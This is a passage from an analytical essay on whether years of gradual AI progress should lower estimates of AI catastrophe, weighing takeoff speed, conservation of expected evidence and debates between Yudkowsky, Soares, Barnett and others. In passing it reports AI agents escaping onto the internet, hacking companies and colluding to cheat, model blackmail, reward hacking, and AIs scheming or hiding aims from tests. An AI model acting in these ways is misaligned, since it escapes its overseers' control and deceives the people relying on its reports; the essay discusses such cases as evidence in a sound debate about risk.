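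A commenter asked instead why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. That question is reasonable if MacAskill is claiming safety, but it doesn't support the claim that an estimate never depended on takeoff speed. Someone who is unsure whether the work will be enough should think that more time makes this more likely, which makes P(D|S) lower than P(D|F).

To see how much lower, suppose researchers start with nothing, have some fixed chance of solving alignment in each year of takeoff, and catastrophe follows if they haven't solved it by the end.

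| Chance of a solution per year | P(D) if takeoff lasts three weeks | P(D) if takeoff lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 86% |
| 20% | 98.7% | 51% |

All three rows look much the same for a three-week takeoff and differ only when there is time to work. A person in the top row can truthfully say that speed hardly matters to their estimate, but only because they think the research is almost hopeless. Saying so therefore gives the estimate no independent support. It just restates that they expect very little from three more years of research, which is what MacAskill asked them to justify.

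Bensinger did give some justification. Paraphrasing a colleague at MIRI, he said that people and weaker AIs would make "basically none" of the necessary progress while racing towards superintelligence. He expected an AI asked to solve alignment to be stumped, confidently wrong or obviously useless, or else clever enough to see that helping wasn't in its interest. These outcomes are possible, but they would need to be so likely that there was little chance of an AI being both able and willing to help, and it's hard to see how anyone could know that before trying.

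Others in the field expect much more. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one participant gave about a 60% chance that AIs won't start scheming against people in most situations until somewhat after they surpass top human experts at almost everything. They gave about a 35% chance that this is true and that people also have enough time to hand alignment research over to those AIs successfully. For someone with those views, much of the chance of survival depends on how long takeoff lasts.

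### What Yudkowsky had written before

Earlier writings give mixed evidence on whether estimates depended on takeoff speed. Collier called fast takeoff a key plank of earlier versions of MIRI's story, and Harms agreed that MIRI had talked about a rapid intelligence explosion since its early days. The idea also mattered in the wider field, where Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* relied on a jump in capabilities in several places. But people can talk about fast takeoff a lot because they expect it, even if their conclusion doesn't depend on it.

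A better source is "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky published in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Kulveit checked the list for discontinuity, by which he meant a sharp break in any important property of AI, such as how generally it can reason or how well it can deceive people. He judged that in thirteen of the reasons (3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12, 13, 26, 30, 31, 34 and 35), discontinuity was the whole point or a significant part of what made the problem so hard and lethal.

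Kulveit reasoned that if every important property changes continuously, there have to be systems in between. Developers who kept testing a model on tasks that reward deception would at some point have one that was somewhat deceptive but not very good at deceiving. They could then slow down or stop, try their ideas for fixing it, and show others what they had found.

This is one reader's judgement, and Yudkowsky would dispute some of it. He insists, for example, that the third item on the list, the first critical try, is a problem at any speed. A count also doesn't measure how much the conclusion depends on the thirteen points. The other thirty may be enough for near-certain doom, or at least one of the thirteen may be indispensable. Still, it would be surprising if removing almost a third of the reasons on a list left the author's confidence unchanged.

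Kulveit thought that continuous progress makes these particular stories of doom less likely, but that different ones take their place.

### When speed matters a little

Harms said that going slowly is broadly helpful, that people benefit from a long period with AI that isn't yet extremely dangerous, and that this is partly why he wants regulations to slow things down. Bensinger conceded less. He compared a slow takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one, which is better but probably still fatal. Both must therefore have different estimates for a fast and a slow takeoff, so both should be at least slightly reassured if a fast takeoff comes to look less likely.

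The reassurance could be very small. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 0.98 if takeoff is fast and 0.93 if it is slow, and their probability of a fast takeoff falls from 0.8 to 0.5:

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.97

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.93 = 0.955

Their estimate falls from 97% to 95.5%. If they kept saying "about 97%", most people wouldn't notice. Even this drop takes a lot of evidence. Greenblatt's two-to-one update would lower their P(F) only to two-thirds and their estimate to 96.3%.

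But the same change raises the chance of survival from 3% to 4.5%, an increase of half. If they became certain of a slow takeoff, it would be 7%, more than double the original 3%. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed has good reason to care about this, since those few points are most of what they can still hope to influence. With eight billion people alive, 1.5 percentage points is 120 million expected lives saved.

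So a person like this can fairly say that gradual progress hasn't changed their overall view, but not that it is irrelevant or that anyone who finds it encouraging is mistaken.

Speed can also matter by affecting whether anyone builds superintelligence. The book's title says what will happen *if* someone does, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make sure nobody does. A slow takeoff might give governments more time to act. Suppose that building superintelligence leads to catastrophe 95% of the time at either speed, that governments halt development in time in 5% of fast takeoffs and 30% of slow ones, and that a halt prevents the catastrophe. Then P(D|F) is about 90% and P(D|S) about 67%. The probability that everyone dies depends a good deal on speed, even though the claim in the title doesn't depend on it at all. An author who defends that claim and is then asked for the probability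 that everyone dies can easily give the wrong answer.

Shlegeris had a related complaint that, in his discussions with MIRI, the people he was arguing with kept switching between saying that something was true and saying that it would be true even if AI improved gradually. In the case of takeoff, one reply is that gradual progress won't last, which supports a high P(F). Another is that gradual progress wouldn't help even if it lasted, which supports a high P(D|S). Someone can believe both, but years of smooth progress count against only the first, so they need to say how much of their confidence depends on the first.

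### Serious risk and near-certain doom

Whether speed matters also depends on what someone is claiming. Suppose a person puts the probability of catastrophe at 98% after a fast takeoff and 40% after a slow one. They will think the risk is extremely serious whatever they learn about speed, because their estimate can't fall below 40%. But to be 95% sure of catastrophe, they also have to be about 95% sure that takeoff will be fast. If they are 80% sure of a fast takeoff, their estimate is 86%, and if they are 50% sure, it is 69%.

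Much of the dispute between Collier and Harms went away once they separated these two claims. Collier already believed the risk was serious. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and said he would be skeptical of any reader who became as confident as Yudkowsky by reading it. He thought it was easy to predict what a godlike AI with the wrong goals would do, but not what people will know about alignment by the time somebody builds one. How much they know by then will depend partly on how long takeoff lasts.

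A commenter under Harms's essay didn't go as far as he did, but leaned more towards Yudkowsky and Soares, and thought it a "medium call" that AI is advancing faster than the science of aligning it, so that people aren't on course to survive without a drastic change. That argument doesn't require a fast takeoff either, since alignment research can also fail to keep up in a slow one. But it does require the gap to last through the whole of a long takeoff, including the part when AI could be doing alignment research too.

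What people should do depends on whether doom is nearly certain or only a serious risk. If superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, the only sensible policy is not to build it. Collier thought that once doom is merely possible, people have to weigh risks against each other and consider how later AI systems would change the situation. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 40% could still decide that a worldwide ban is the best option, but they would have to show that it beats several more years of careful work, and the length of the takeoff would be one of the first things they needed to know.

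## Can other news cancel the reassurance?

Someone whose estimate does depend on takeoff speed can still end up where they started, if they also learn things that make catastrophe more likely at a given speed. The earlier formula multiplied the change in P(F) by the gap between P(D|F) and P(D|S). Other news adds two terms:

change in P(D) = (P(F|E) − P(F)) × (P(D|F) − P(D|S)) + P(F|E) × (change in P(D|F)) + P(S|E) × (change in P(D|S))

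The first term is the reassurance from gradual progress, calculated with the old conditional estimates. The other two terms are the extra danger in fast and slow takeoffs, weighted by how likely each now is.

In the worked example, gradual progress lowered P(F) from 0.5 to one-third and the estimate from 0.40 to 0.33. To bring the estimate back to 0.40, the other news has to add about 6.7 percentage points overall. It can do this in several ways:

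| What the news makes more dangerous | Estimate if takeoff is fast | Estimate if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of takeoff | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.20 → 0.27 |
| Only slow takeoff | 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.30 |
| Only fast takeoff | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.20 |

News of a fast takeoff would have to shift this person's estimate more than news of a slow one, because they now think a fast takeoff is only half as likely.

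All this assumes that the other news has no bearing on speed, but the most discussed news of November 2026 did. In *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), Häggström quotes Ajeya Cotra, who called METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She thought it much bigger than the news that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone could reasonably become more worried after reading METR's report. But if that is because it puts their P(F) back at 0.5, they have lost the reassurance rather than had it cancelled by other news, and they should no longer say that takeoff looks slow.

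### Does a slow takeoff bring the date forward?

A slow takeoff may itself be partly bad news. Raemon pointed out that early AI would help with AI research, so superhuman AI could arrive sooner and leave people less time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten notes that the slow curve is higher at every point when both kinds of takeoff are drawn on one graph. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which sets out Davidson's model, finds that AI arrives earlier once the model includes work done by systems below human level.

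The link between slow takeoffs and earlier dates can't cancel the reassurance for someone who already knew about it, because their P(D|S) of 0.2 already accounts for what usually comes with a slow takeoff, including an earlier date. The date is news only if it is early even for a slow takeoff. If they hadn't noticed the link, their 0.2 was too low, and their original P(D) should have been above 0.40.

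Kokotajlo also wrote, in a forum comment, that slow takeoff means shorter timelines, but he used this as an argument against slow takeoff. In another comment he applied Christiano's definition of slow takeoff to human-level AI arriving in 2030. The world economy should then double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029, so growth should already be picking up. He saw no sign of that. Short timelines and a slow takeoff are hard to combine with an economy that hasn't begun to accelerate. Kokotajlo had separate reasons to expect AI soon, so he mostly moved towards a fast takeoff. Christiano and Cotra saw the same economy but mostly moved towards later AI, because they were more confident in a slow takeoff than in short timelines.

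Starting from the same technology, a slow takeoff reaches superhuman AI before a fast one does, but it also rules out AI arriving soon. A slow takeoff has to show up in the economy years beforehand, so every year of ordinary growth postpones the earliest date at which it could finish.

Christiano now thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year. If it did, world output would not have time to double over four years first, so takeoff would be fast by his test. For anyone who uses that test, then, news that AI is close mostly raises P(F).

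### Could an earlier start be safer?

MacAskill leans slightly towards thinking that speeding AI up now would be good, though he says he keeps changing his mind. He thinks an intelligence explosion that began earlier would be more spread out. Fewer chips would be available, so software improvements alone couldn't go as far, and society would take notice sooner and have longer to invest in alignment. He also thinks it would have been good if researchers had found human-level algorithms at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field of AI began, because AI could then have improved only as fast as people built computers. A commenter replied that this would have started an intelligence explosion before anyone had considered alignment.

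*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a fuller version of the case, though its authors only partly believe it. If AI development pauses while chip production continues, unused computing power builds up, and the next AI systems can use it all at once. Using the chips as they appear brings AI sooner but makes its progress smoother. This is worthwhile if time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. During takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and governments would have something concrete to regulate.

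One commenter guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose about three months later. On those numbers, a pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is less than twice as valuable as a month now. Another commenter thought a month during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the three lost months worth five times as much as the six gained. A third objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

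Anyone who argues that an early date cancels the reassurance therefore has to explain why an early date makes things worse. If MacAskill is right, an early date could lower P(D|S) instead.

### Racing, regulation and alignment

The years of gradual progress also brought news about how companies and governments were behaving. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord explained why he wasn't sure whether to raise or lower his estimate of AI risk. *The Precipice*, his 2020 book, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. Since then, the leading systems had changed from agents that learned to win games into language models, which weren't inherently agents and had been trained on a vast amount of writing about human values. He thought their abilities might level off near those of the people who wrote their training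 text. But the largest companies on Earth had begun to race each other, which he expected to lead to riskier releases. Governments had done well, with 28 countries and the EU signing a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley in Britain.

Ord named the news on each side, including some that suggested a slower takeoff. He didn't say how much weight each item deserved, so a listener couldn't check that they roughly cancelled. AI abilities also haven't levelled off since then, so anyone who was reassured in 2024 by the possibility that they would should be somewhat less reassured now.

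Greenblatt made a similar list in 2026. He now thought companies could predict and control the results of training better than he had expected. He was also less worried that AIs would start reasoning in a form people can't read before fully automating AI research. But he now thought AI companies were less competent and political will was weaker, and he expected AI sooner and a somewhat faster takeoff. Overall, he thought the technical problem looked easier at any given level of AI ability, but that the world was handling it worse. Since he counted takeoff speed as bad news, he had no reassurance from slow takeoff to cancel.

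Some of the good news about alignment would add to the reassurance. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Greenblatt found that basic methods of scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AIs smarter than they are, worked better than he expected. The researcher David Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he expected, though the low end of his range for existential risk is still 5%. If news like this takes three points off someone's estimate at both speeds, the bad news has to add almost ten points to keep them at 0.40.

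There is plenty of bad news. Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, that nobody has fully solved dishonesty or reward hacking, where an AI games the measure of success instead of doing the task. He wants alignment to improve faster, and doubts that current AIs are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's systems onto the internet, hacked other companies, and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Christiano worries about racing and about the leading companies' poor security. If a rival country steals a model or a breakthrough, stopping development becomes harder, even after people discover that the systems are too dangerous.

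Part of the case for a low P(D|S) was that clumsy AIs would misbehave while they were still too weak to do much damage, and that people would respond. Someone whose 0.2 rests on that partly expected incidents such as the escaped agents. They should become more worried if governments and companies then ignore such an incident, or if the AIs did much more damage than expected. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff seems more likely to go well, but isn't unambiguously safer, because it would also bring massive economic and social change before superhuman AI arrives.

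### When the hoped-for sign doesn't appear

An estimate can also rise without any surprising bad news. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so a mile from here. There is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, because you will know that you are heading for a waterfall, even though you will have learned nothing about how dangerous waterfalls are.

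A long stall in AI progress would suggest that AGI is less likely to arrive soon, but steady progress can increase someone's worry even when it is gradual. Suppose that in 2020 someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it comes, with no risk otherwise. Their overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Several years of steady progress then convince them that AGI is 90% likely. Because the progress has been gradual, they also lower their estimate of catastrophe given AGI to 30%. Their overall estimate still rises to 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, because AGI is now much more likely to arrive.

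This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence as long as a lack of steady progress would have lowered their estimate. In 1,000 possible futures, it could work like this:

| | Futures | AGI by 2040 | Catastrophes | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 400 | 360 | 108 | 0.27 |
| No steady progress | 600 | 140 | 92 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 0.20 |

In the second row, AGI usually doesn't come. When it does, it comes through a sudden breakthrough, and about two-thirds of those futures end in catastrophe. So this person is alarmed by sudden breakthroughs and is still right to become more worried after years without one, though only because they had real doubts about steady progress.

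The approach of AGI can also explain only a limited rise in someone's estimate of the risk. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. If he had become certain that someone would build it, and learned nothing else, his estimate would have risen only to 5/65, or about 8%. He soon realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he faced such machines, and he more than doubled his estimate. He thinks he may have received enough worrying evidence in the meantime to justify the increase, but he also thinks he may simply have been wrong in 2021.

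### How to tell news from an excuse

Every year brings some bad news about AI, so someone who doesn't want to lower their estimate can always find a reason not to. News should count against the reassurance only if they can name it and it surprised them. They should also judge how much it raises their estimate without considering how much reassurance they need to cancel.

Stating exactly what the other news is makes it easier to notice when it is old. In *One Argument Against An Army*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a country, Freedonia, that blames its neighbour Sylvania for a series of meteor strikes. Whenever someone offers a reason to doubt this, the accusers repeat the same three reasons for believing it. Each time they have three arguments against one, so they grow more confident, even though they had already counted those three reasons. Similarly, someone who responds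 to every year of gradual progress by saying that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence is repeating something they already knew when they chose 0.6 and 0.2.

The more surprising a piece of news is, the more it should change a person's estimate. Suppose someone thinks that racing between big companies adds ten points to the danger at either takeoff speed. If they gave racing a 90% chance beforehand, their estimates already included nine of those points, and seeing the race adds only one. To get the 6.7 points that the worked example needs, they must have given racing only about a one-third chance. Ord said in 2024 that people had long known about the dangers of racing, though he described the race between the largest companies as something new.

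People sometimes leave a record of how surprised they were. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to 2027 and called the acceleration at Anthropic very unexpected. They could point to an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, who had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The acceleration was real news, but it was news about pace, so it can't show that anything other than speed has become more dangerous.

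The best way to judge the size of an update fairly is to do it in advance. In January 2025, Greenblatt's *How will we update about scheming?* gave a 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be secretly plotting against their creators, and described in numbers how he expected to change his mind. An unpublished forecast he wrote in October 2024 gave only about a 4% chance of such scheming in an AI significantly more capable than Anthropic's Mythos Preview. So when people later told him that current models were better behaved than many had feared, he could answer that he had mostly expected this and the update was not that big.

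Someone who made no forecast can still ask what they would have done if the same bad news had come without the gradual progress. In the worked example, not seeing gradual progress would have raised the estimate to 0.50. If the news about racing adds 6.7 points whether or not progress is gradual, it should have raised the estimate further, to about 0.57. A person who would have stopped at 0.50 doesn't believe the news should raise the estimate, and so can't use it to justify staying at 0.40 now.

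## When does an unmoved estimate show one-sided reasoning?

Suppose someone's estimate hasn't moved after years of gradual progress, and none of the explanations so far fits. A jump would have alarmed them, they never gave much weight to a stall, and they can't name any bad news that surprised them. The most likely remaining explanation is that they count bad news as evidence and ignore good news.

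In a 2018 conversation, Carlsmith heard a person worried about AI say they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". (An a priori argument relies on reasoning without observations.) Carlsmith allows that the remark was offhand, but says that evidence doesn't work that way.

Updating on bad news but ignoring good news can produce a large error over time. Suppose someone starts with a 40% probability of catastrophe and gets one piece of news a year. Bad news multiplies their odds of catastrophe by 1.5, and good news should divide them by 1.5. After five bad years and five good ones, they should be back at 40%. If they ignore the good years, they will be at about 84%, even though they had a specific, true reason for each update they made.

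### Collier's charge against the book

Collier thinks the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* seems "selectively permeable to evidence". She says Yudkowsky and Soares include facts that support their argument and otherwise fall back on pure reason.

One of Collier's examples is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage at a married journalist. The book cites Sydney as a case of an AI growing into an alien shape, but doesn't mention that companies have since learned to prevent most behaviour of this kind. When Collier wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare. She agrees that the present fixes may not work on far more capable systems. But anyone who argues this has to explain why they count Sydney's faults, but not the fixes, as evidence about those systems. They may have a good explanation,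 since a patch can hide a fault without removing it.

Her other example is about how people make AI. The book spends a chapter on how engineers grow AIs through training instead of crafting them by hand, and treats this as a reason to expect strange values. Yet in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would craft AIs by hand, and he reached the same conclusion by arguing that an AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself. This looks a lot like Gaia's trial, where a good life and a bad life both counted as proof of her guilt. It may not be the same mistake, because someone can coherently think that crafted and grown AIs are equally deadly for different reasons. But then learning that AIs are grown shouldn't make them more worried. If it does, learning that AIs are crafted would have had to reassure them.

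A popular book is weak evidence of how its authors reason, because every advocate leaves things out. To show that Yudkowsky and Soares update one-sidedly, we would need to know what they would have concluded if AIs had never misbehaved. One reader was pretty sure they would have concluded the same thing. If so, the incidents in the book illustrate their view but aren't evidence for it, and the right criticism is that nothing changes their minds, rather than that only bad news does.

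### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make roughly this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A theory is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for a murderous superintelligence as proof. They call a theory without any such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

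Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, and didn't predict that AIs this good at language and reasoning would be so easy to make friendly. They say that each time, the pair argued afterwards that their theories had been compatible with the new evidence all along. They call this closer to theology than to science, and contrast it with belief in a flat Earth, which they say is false but at least starts from something people observed.

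The three run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, and they open their essay by saying that critics think the company's work will destroy the world. They have an interest in the critics being wrong, so, as with Demski's clever arguer, readers should move toward their view only if they argue for it better than expected.

Barnett and colleagues' best evidence of a double standard is in the book's online appendix, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by one of Anthropic's models, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts from the chatbot Grok. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. When discussing friendly behaviour, however, they call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies train a chatbot over and over until it says friendly things. Barnett and colleagues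 reply that we could explain away anyone's kindness this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

The cookie comparison leaves out the AI's training. If an employer had sacked every previous assistant who didn't bring cookies, the cookies would be much weaker evidence about this one. So good behaviour by a trained AI can be much weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to have good or bad aims, and that it would behave well in 99% of tests if its aims were good and 95% if they were bad. A good result lowers their probability of bad aims from 50% to 49%, while a bad result raises it to 83%. These unequal updates satisfy the theorem because a 97% chance of a one-point fall balances a 3% chance of a 33-point rise.

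Even a one-point change matters, because about 39 good results should cancel a bad one if the tests are independent. Someone who counts every incident but none of the uneventful conversations is making the mistake Carlsmith described, even if they are right that each conversation is very weak evidence.

Barnett and colleagues overreach too. They say the theory would "most naturally predict" that we'd catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely do. If that's true, the theory does make a prediction about present AI, and the prediction has failed, so they can't also say that it makes none. Their complaint works better against the two men than against the theory, because people can hold a testable theory and still refuse to accept the result of the test.

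### How defenders replied

Some defenders deny that the theory predicts murderous plots yet. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, S.K. argues that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. AIs can also often tell when people are testing them. If this is right, well-meaning and ill-meaning AIs should both behave well for now, and good behaviour is almost no evidence either way. This is the best of the replies, but as AIs become able to escape and support themselves, S.K. will have to give their good behaviour more weight.

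S.K. is less convincing on whether the drives of present AIs are alien or human. Barnett and colleagues said that everything on the list of six was recognisably human, since Hitler, for example, was a real person. S.K. cites odder cases, such as an obsession with spirals in GPT-4o and some Claude models, but adds that human drives would not be reassuring either, because aligning AIs that had them might be as hard as preventing Germans from becoming Nazis. If both kinds of drive are equally dangerous, evidence that some are alien is no reason for extra worry.

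Barnett and colleagues also say companies made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing the problems that appeared. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company improves each version of its AI but still doesn't notice when one goes wrong, because nobody can read its reasoning. The scenario shows how this method could fail, but not how likely that failure is.

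A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay objected to its demand for empirical evidence, saying that people have to rely on logical argument because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers do get AIs to deceive them in experiments, sceptics dismiss the result as artificial. If so, those sceptics are also counting only one kind of evidence. Anyone reassured when such an experiment finds no deception has to be at least a little worried when it finds some.

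Another commenter thought the essay had attacked a weak version of the argument. They said an AI needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human might be a disaster too. Someone else replied that this is a different argument from the one Yudkowsky and Soares make. Both seem right. Refuting the book wouldn't show that AI is safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares can't justify their confidence with an argument they didn't make.

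Kokotajlo had already answered an earlier version of Barnett's complaint. He thought people should call a theory unfalsifiable only in comparison with a rival. If pessimists and optimists expect the same events until it is too late, neither side's theory can be tested against the other's, and optimists can't count this in their favour. The complaint frustrated him because MIRI had said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, and nearly everyone else had denied both claims. Many of them now accept that AGI is coming but call the claim that it will kill everyone unfalsifiable.

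This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an untestable theory must be false. It doesn't justify near-certainty, though. MIRI deserves credit for expecting AGI when others didn't, but that success is only weak evidence about whether AGI will be lethal.

Yudkowsky answers that endpoints can be easier to predict than the paths to them. One of his defenders gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say exactly when it will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. Barnett accepted that such cases exist, but pointed out that physicists and chemists have strong evidence for the endpoints they predict. He hadn't seen comparable evidence that AGI leads to human extinction.

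### Three people at 80%

Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena each put the probability of catastrophe at 0.80. By the end of next year they will learn whether AI progress has sped up sharply, and whether a promising alignment method works on stronger models. They give each a 50% chance. The table shows what each person's estimate would be after learning each possible result on its own.

| | Progress speeds up | Progress stays steady | Method fails | Method works |
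|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Tom | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lena | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

If progress stays steady, all three will still say 0.80 for different reasons, and an onlooker won't be able to tell them apart. Priya's estimate doesn't depend on takeoff speed, although other news can change it. Tom thinks nothing anyone could see before the catastrophe would lower his estimate. Lena would raise hers after bad news but refuses to lower it after good news.

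Only Lena violates the theorem. Her average later estimate is 0.85 on either question, so her current estimate of 0.80 is inconsistent. Raising it to 0.85 today would fix this, as long as she would lower it to 0.80 after good news. An unmoved estimate is therefore evidence of one-sided reasoning only if we also know that the opposite news would have moved it.

Tom is coherent, but he may not realise that his position also rules out evidence in his favour. His possible later estimates have to average out to his present one, so if no observation could lower it, none could raise it. He can't say that Sydney, the blackmail or the pace of research at Anthropic proved him right. A commenter on Barnett's earlier complaint made this point about MIRI, arguing that if events had made its researchers more confident, different events would have made them less confident, so their theory was falsifiable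 all along. Likewise, if Yudkowsky and Soares meant the list of six misbehaviours as evidence, a clean record would have had to lower their estimate.

Tom could still be right. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge can carry cars but will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry. Thousands of cars then cross safely, as the engineer expected, and this gives nobody a reason to send a lorry. The engineer's confidence comes from the calculation and from earlier tests of the steel, which other engineers can check. Tom needs something similar. He also has to change his mind if someone finds a mistake in his argument, because he is immune only to new observations. (Another commenter pointed out that mathematicians learn things without observing anything new. Tom could become more confident in that way too, but then he should cite the reasoning and not the news.)

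Tom's estimate, like the forecast about the head of state, has to fall as time passes if it has a deadline. If he gives a 0.80 probability to a catastrophe by 2040, including 0.10 for one before 2030, then reaching 2030 without one should lower his estimate to about 0.78.

### The same rule for sceptics and optimists

Anyone who was reassured by gradual progress has to become more worried when they see signs of a fast takeoff, such as a run of quick doublings in research speed. They can dismiss these measurements as too noisy only if they also dismissed equally noisy measurements that were reassuring.

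Barnett and colleagues have a similar obligation. In 2025 they treated the good behaviour of AIs in everyday use as direct evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, so they should treat the agents that have since escaped from OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies as some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. This evidence may be weak, since nobody has shown that those agents wanted to kill anyone, and Barnett and colleagues had already named cheating of this general kind as a plausible risk.

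The lower someone's estimate of the risk, the less probability they can consistently give to becoming worried later. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk at one in five million. Thorstad now considers even that too high and doubts that such estimates make sense. By the limit derived earlier, someone with this estimate can give at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever rise to 1%.

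Sceptics who expect AI to keep improving can violate conservation of expected evidence. Suppose someone thinks it more likely than not that the next generation of AI will be very impressive. If seeing it would raise their probability of doom to 1%, that probability should already be above 0.5%. Or suppose they put doom below one in a thousand, but would go above 1% if a leading scientific journal published the case for it. If they give such a paper even a 10% chance of appearing, they should already be above one in a thousand.

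The limit is just as strict for people who are nearly certain of doom. Carlsmith also warns against trusting a future self only when its views shift in one direction. Someone who thinks meeting a very advanced AI might frighten them, and who would treat that fear as insight, can't decide in advance to dismiss feeling calmer as a bias.

### A record to write in advance

The best protection against Lena's mistake is to write down both reactions before the news arrives. The record below covers the same three events for two invented people, a worried one at 0.70 and a sceptic at 0.05.

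| Observation before 2030 | Person | Probability | Estimate if seen | Estimate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress doubles in speed twice more | Worried | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| | Sceptic | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| A company finds that a model hid a harmful aim from its safety tests | Worried | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| | Sceptic | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| World output grows by more than 5% in a year | Worried | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
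| | Sceptic | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.055 |

Both of them would find faster economic growth reassuring, because they see it as a sign of a slow takeoff.

They are free to choose every number except the last one in each row, which follows from the others:

estimate if not seen = (present estimate − probability × estimate if seen) ÷ (1 − probability)

For the worried person's first row, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.40 × 0.76) ÷ 0.60, or 0.66. It can also reveal impossible combinations of answers. If the sceptic gave the hidden aim a 50% chance and said it would raise their estimate to 0.20, the formula would give −0.10, which is not a possible probability. To keep those two answers, the sceptic would need a starting estimate of at least 0.10.

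Each row considers one observation by itself, so both people need to redo the remaining rows once one event has happened. They also need to agree on details, such as whose measure of AI progress to use, or they will argue about whether the event happened.

Comparing the two records also addresses the complaint about unfalsifiable theories. The worried person gives the hidden aim a probability of 0.50 and the sceptic gives it 0.10. If a company finds one, that is five-to-one evidence for the worried person's view of AI over the sceptic's. If nobody does, it is 1.8-to-one evidence the other way. In the discussion of Barnett's earlier complaint, one pessimist predicted that people would continue to have no clear theory of alignment, and that prediction could go into such a record.

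Sometimes a person reviewing their record will realise that their starting estimate was wrong. Carlsmith thinks they should then say "oops" and move to a better one, even if it makes them look inconsistent. They should record the change as a correction, so that nobody, including them, later mistakes it for a response to new evidence.

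## Does the principle bind people whose probabilities are rough?

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem about an ideal reasoner, whose beliefs all fit together, who has a probability for every claim and has worked out everything that follows from what they know, and who changes their mind only when they observe something. Nobody's beliefs about AI meet these conditions. Someone who gives catastrophe a 40% probability may have just made up the number, without asking what they would say after a slow takeoff. They could fairly object that a rule for ideal reasoners doesn't determine how they should respond when progress turns out to be gradual.

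Carlsmith gives a good example of misusing the rule. Someone demands your probability that the next president will be a potato. You say one in 10^50, and when they call that stupid, you say one in 10^40. They then accuse you of irrationality, because a second ago you should have thought it almost impossible that your estimate would ever rise ten-billion-fold. The accusation is silly, since neither number was a considered belief. Carlsmith thinks estimates of AI catastrophe are much more worth arguing about. But they are still rough, and people can change a rough estimate without new evidence or fail to change it when evidence arrives.

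### New arguments and old mistakes

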